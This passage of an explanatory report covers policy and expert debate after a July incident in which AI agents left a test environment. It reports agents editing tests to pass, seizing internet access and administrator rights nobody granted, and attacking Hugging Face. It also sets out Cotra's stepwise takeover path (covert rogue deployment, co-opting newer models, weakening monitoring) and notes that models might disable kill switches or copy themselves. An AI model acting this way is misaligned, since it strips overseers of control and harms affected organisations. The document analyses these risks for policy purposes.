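The division between accidents and adversaries is harder to apply. RAND's participants could not tell who or what was attacking, and even with a complete account of the July incident, it is unclear which kind it was. The agents deliberately worked around obstacles, but their goal was to pass a test, and they showed little sign of trying to defeat human control. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework doesn't explain how people would tell the two apart. It would also reserve the slower, authorised response for an adversary, which might be the faster threat. It would be better to decide what to automate by how much harm a mistaken response would do. Pausing one agent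 does little harm whatever the cause, but software should not be allowed to switch off a country's electricity because of a single alarm.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its models' role in the attack. The bill would apply to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. A company would have to comply if it offered such a system to outside customers and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

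Covered companies would have to be able to stop the system, cut off its users and shut it down. They would have 15 days to report a serious incident. The Department of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Department and the head of national intelligence. A company could ask Homeland Security to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime, or risk a fine of up to $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the model and records of its activity.

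According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Lieu and Moran's bill would give the government a clearer procedure for such shutdowns.

Lieu's office also says that the bill addresses the problems the July incident exposed, but the bill might not have applied to that incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the attack began in a test of a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that this exclusion no longer applied once the agents had left the test environment. But the bill's rules cover only companies that sell access to the system involved, so the unreleased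 model would still fall outside them.

The reporting deadline would do little to speed up the response. A report due 15 days after OpenAI's alert on 19 July would have arrived on 3 August, three weeks after Hugging Face locked the agents out. The department could act sooner if it learned of the incident some other way. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* adds that a model might disable the switch or copy itself elsewhere. Putting the switch on a separate machine would make it harder to disable, but no company can switch off a copy running on somebody else's server.

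In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, the bill's supporters will have to reintroduce it in January.

### Automatic cut-offs and false alarms

Automatic cut-offs work without waiting for people to investigate and argue. Reactors and stock exchanges already use them, and the five-second pause in the Flash Crash probably helped end it. An AI company could automatically pause an agent that tries to reach a forbidden network or starts more copies than its task allows, and have a person check afterwards. By contrast, OpenAI's new rules allow people 30 minutes to investigate first.

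False alarms would far outnumber real ones because dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, one of which is dangerous, and its detector wrongly stops one harmless session in a thousand. Each day, the detector would stop about 1,000 harmless sessions and at most one dangerous one. If each took ten minutes to review, the company would need about 21 full-time reviewers. A large company could afford that, but reviewers who see almost nothing but false alarms may eventually dismiss a real one.

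Stopping a system is worthwhile when the probability that the alarm is real exceeds the cost of stopping divided by the harm it would prevent. If pausing an agent costs $100 and could prevent $10 million in damage, the company should pause it even if there is only a one in 50,000 chance that the alarm is real. If shutting down a national network costs $10 billion and could prevent $100 billion in damage, officials need to be more than 10% sure. The calculation is easy for a single agent, but nobody could estimate the figures for a national network with much confidence during a crisis.

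Businesses and hospitals that depend on an AI system would also suffer if it suddenly stopped, and TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the same concern about shutdowns ordered under Lieu's bill. An attacker might even trigger a cut-off to cause that disruption. Gruetzemacher wants a circuit-breaker that leaves the AI disconnected if the breaker itself fails, which is safe only if the people who rely on the AI have an alternative. The bill would have officials consider requiring companies to be able to switch users to a backup or an earlier version.

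Limits on growth are probably the least disruptive cut-offs. A cloud company could freeze a new account that suddenly rents 35 servers until it has confirmed who is paying. A legitimate start-up would lose an afternoon of work.

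## What experts expect, and why they disagree

Freezing a suspicious account disrupts so little that a cloud company should do it even if loss of control is very unlikely. Slowing AI development would be far more disruptive, so the case for it depends much more on how likely loss of control is. Experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from about one in a thousand to near certainty.

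### How the question changes the answer

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. 2,778 people replied, about 15% of those contacted. Different respondents saw different versions of a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

| What might cause the catastrophe | Respondents | Median | Mean |
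|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |
| People's inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from that cause can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind. Yet the median estimate was twice as high among respondents whose question mentioned a failure of control. Naming a cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine. The means differ less than the medians. Many people answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

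The low response rate adds to the uncertainty. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%. If 40% of respondents did, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 6% to 91%, because 85% didn't reply. The true share is unlikely to be near either extreme, but nobody can correct the result without knowing why so many people didn't respond.

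The time period matters even more. Also in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong records. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. For a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. They disagreed much less about whether AI would eventually go badly than about how soon it would and how severe the harm would be.

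Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts measured attitudes rather than probability estimates. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the formal argument about shutdown. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Learning about these concepts may make experts more worried, or experts who are already worried may be more likely to learn about them.

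All three studies predate the summer of 2026, so they can't show how that summer's incidents changed anyone's mind. Since then, public debate has relied more on individuals' estimates of the probability of "doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists several: 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. These figures aren't directly comparable, because some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Hinton called such estimates wild guesses.

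A survey that asked only about "loss of control" would have the same problem. Chin and colleagues count any failure to achieve one's goals through a system as loss of control, so a respondent who shared their definition could reasonably answer 100%. Another respondent who thought the loss had to be permanent might answer 2%, even if the two agreed on the facts.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report gives no figure for the likelihood of a loss of control. According to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), the report calls the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous", and says current systems show early signs of some relevant abilities but not enough to cause a loss of control. The report was written before the July attack on Hugging Face.

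### Cotra's path to takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of that attack, went much further in a personal post in late August. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her judgement that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a complete AI takeover. Her starting point was the kind of cheating known six months earlier, when single agents edited the tests they were supposed to pass. The figure is her impression of distance, not a probability, and the second half could be much harder than the first.

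Cotra also made a forecast that people can check more easily. She expected agents to be capable of setting up a covert, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months, or roughly by the end of February 2027. She then described how this could lead to a takeover:

1. Agents establish the rogue deployment.
2. They draw in newer, more capable models and try to make them serve the group's interests.
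3. Together they weaken the company's security and monitoring.
4. The company hands over more and more of its work, until the agents control how it develops future AI.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those systems, which lets the agents seize power by force.

Some readers thought Cotra was predicting a takeover within six months. One listed possible mechanisms, from advanced nanotechnology to a sudden coup by robots, and doubted that most of them would exist by then. In the version of the post that Cotra expanded a few days later, the six months clearly apply only to the rogue deployment. This answers the complaint about timing, but her case for the later steps is still mainly that they seem plausible.

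The step involving newer models would be difficult if the agents had to get their successors to share their aims, since AI companies can't yet do that reliably themselves. But the agents might not need to. On 19 July, agents running a different model picked up the earlier group's notes at OpenAI and continued its work, although nobody had trained them to be loyal to it.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that the public evidence didn't rule out a lasting rogue deployment at OpenAI, given the administrator access agents had gained there, though he doubted one existed. The outside investigation did not cover that part of the incident.

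A long chain of steps also helps explain why estimates differ so widely. If each of Cotra's five steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a 33% chance, but if each has a 50% chance, the whole chain has only a 3% chance. Two people who differ moderately on every step can therefore reach estimates about ten times apart. Neither figure is the total risk of takeover, since there may be other routes to it.

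### Amodei's warning and his plan

Two weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as July's but more capable could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers). He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He cited the July incident and the pace of AI development, which he said had increased drastically since about the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. He didn't explain how he arrived at the timeframe or the damage estimate.

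Several security specialists were unconvinced that AI agents could take over the internet. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes Numa Dhamani of iVerify, who considers a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because it has so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said that an ordinary botnet runs almost free on other people's devices, while AI agents need a model and expensive chips. He called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet", since a company that sells access to its model can cut the agents off, and even if they use an open model, somebody has to supply the computing power.

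The limit Lee describes applies more to the number of agents than to the number of hijacked machines. A few hundred agents could write an ordinary worm, which needs no AI to spread. Sabin reports that researchers at the company Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could take over WeChat accounts and pass itself to each victim's contacts without anyone clicking on anything. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel said that agents could cause worldwide damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. So Amodei's "entire internet" looks like an exaggeration, but agents wouldn't need to hijack all of it to cause damage on the scale he describes.

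Amodei proposed three steps to slow the improvement of AI without stopping it. AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, to check safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought that a pause would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful.

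Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same within hours. In November, Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

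In the November essay, Amodei also argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments do, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. An estimate of 20% therefore includes a guess about how people will respond, and a warning may turn out to be wrong because people acted on it.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor set out the main opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. Electric power did little to raise productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and production around it. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against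 itself, but self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop through a similar feedback loop, because their mistakes can kill people.

On loss of control, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power. They argue that a highly capable system can do little without access to money, machines or authority, and that people decide whether to grant that access. Before a hospital or an army lets a system make important decisions, it will normally want to see the system do well at less important ones, which gives people a chance to spot dangerous behaviour early. Ordinary safeguards, such as limited permissions, monitoring and circuit-breakers, can restrain a system even if nobody has found a way to give it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures against a superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

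The 2025 essay placed most of the risk in the use of AI products and treated the speed of laboratory progress as not directly relevant. But in July, AI agents attacked another company from inside a test, before OpenAI had released the main model involved. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They were also too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

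But they maintain that known methods of control would have prevented the July attack. They want more research on control because more capable agents will need better methods, and they expect extra money to achieve more there than in alignment, the effort to give AI the right goals. They would make companies liable for what their agents do and set standards for how AI companies run themselves. They also think the incidents support their prediction that dangerous behaviour will emerge gradually, since the agents attracted worldwide attention while still bad at hiding and far from causing serious harm.

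Narayanan (2026) said in a talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. That is a large exception, because recursive self-improvement is the development that worries Amodei most. Narayanan posted the talk on 13 July, before the public knew of the attack. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on LessWrong, argues that gradual effects would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, but accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right.

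### What drives the estimates apart

Much of the disagreement is about how much power an AI would gain from its capabilities. The July agents took internet access and administrator rights that nobody had granted them, which counts against the idea that people control what AI can access. But they ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off. Agents can probably seize poorly defended computers before anyone chooses to adopt the agents, but gaining command of a factory or an army by hacking would be much harder. Kapoor and Narayanan now treat hacking as a special case for this reason. Cotra's scenario avoids the delay of slow adoption by starting inside AI companies, which presumably start using new models sooner than hospitals do.

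People also disagree about whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Suppose attackers need 30 days to turn a published security fix into a working attack, and owners take 60 days to install the fix, leaving their machines exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day and owners still take 60, the exposure nearly doubles to 59 days. If AI also helps owners install the fix within ten days, the exposure falls to nine. The outcome therefore depends partly on how quickly ordinary organisations change their habits, so the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe helps attackers here. They accept that AI may plausibly help attackers more than defenders, and want governments to act before anyone is certain.

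The remaining dispute is whether warnings will come in time. Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to reveal themselves while they are still fairly harmless, as the July agents did. Cotra isn't sure people will get another warning as clear. She thinks the July agents could easily have hidden better if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scorer. Companies might also hide the problem by training away its visible signs. If she is right, we would learn little from a year without visible incidents, because a well-hidden rogue deployment looks the same from outside as none at all.

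Even a clear warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after the alarm on 27 June. Both camps would do well to consider two questions that the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) suggests policymakers ask of any proposal: what evidence would change their minds, and is it likely to arrive before the harm becomes irreversible?

### How much weight expert opinion deserves

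Weather forecasters learn by seeing whether thousands of their forecasts were right. Nobody has had such practice at predicting AI takeovers, so a good record on other subjects is only weak evidence of skill at this one. Such records also don't settle the argument, because people on both sides have good ones. Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that some people with impressive forecasting records take the prospect of imminent superintelligence seriously, but the sceptics in the 2023 exercise had strong records too.

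Experts also choose their field, and people who consider loss of control absurd rarely make a career of studying it. Cotra's job at METR is to work out how AI might escape control, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, so it isn't surprising that she takes the possibility seriously. Security specialists spend their careers fixing problems caused by careless companies, and many of them saw carelessness in what happened in July. Each group knows things the other doesn't, but a poll of either would mostly reflect who chose to join it.

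There are commercial interests on every side of the debate. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Lawfare applies the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" to warnings that also advertise a product's power. Investors who complain that a slowdown would protect the leading companies have their own investments at stake, and several of the security specialists who answered Amodei work for firms that sell security.

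A speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but not enough reason to reject it. Amodei's dates deserve little weight because he didn't explain how he reached them, and that would be true even if he owned no shares. Statements deserve more weight when they go against the speaker's interests. Jacob Coxon was resigning from Anthropic when he put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at 10%. His willingness to leave is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that 10% is right. Kapoor and Narayanan's admissions are more informative because they identify specific predictions that failed, and because the two have staked their reputations on the opposite view.
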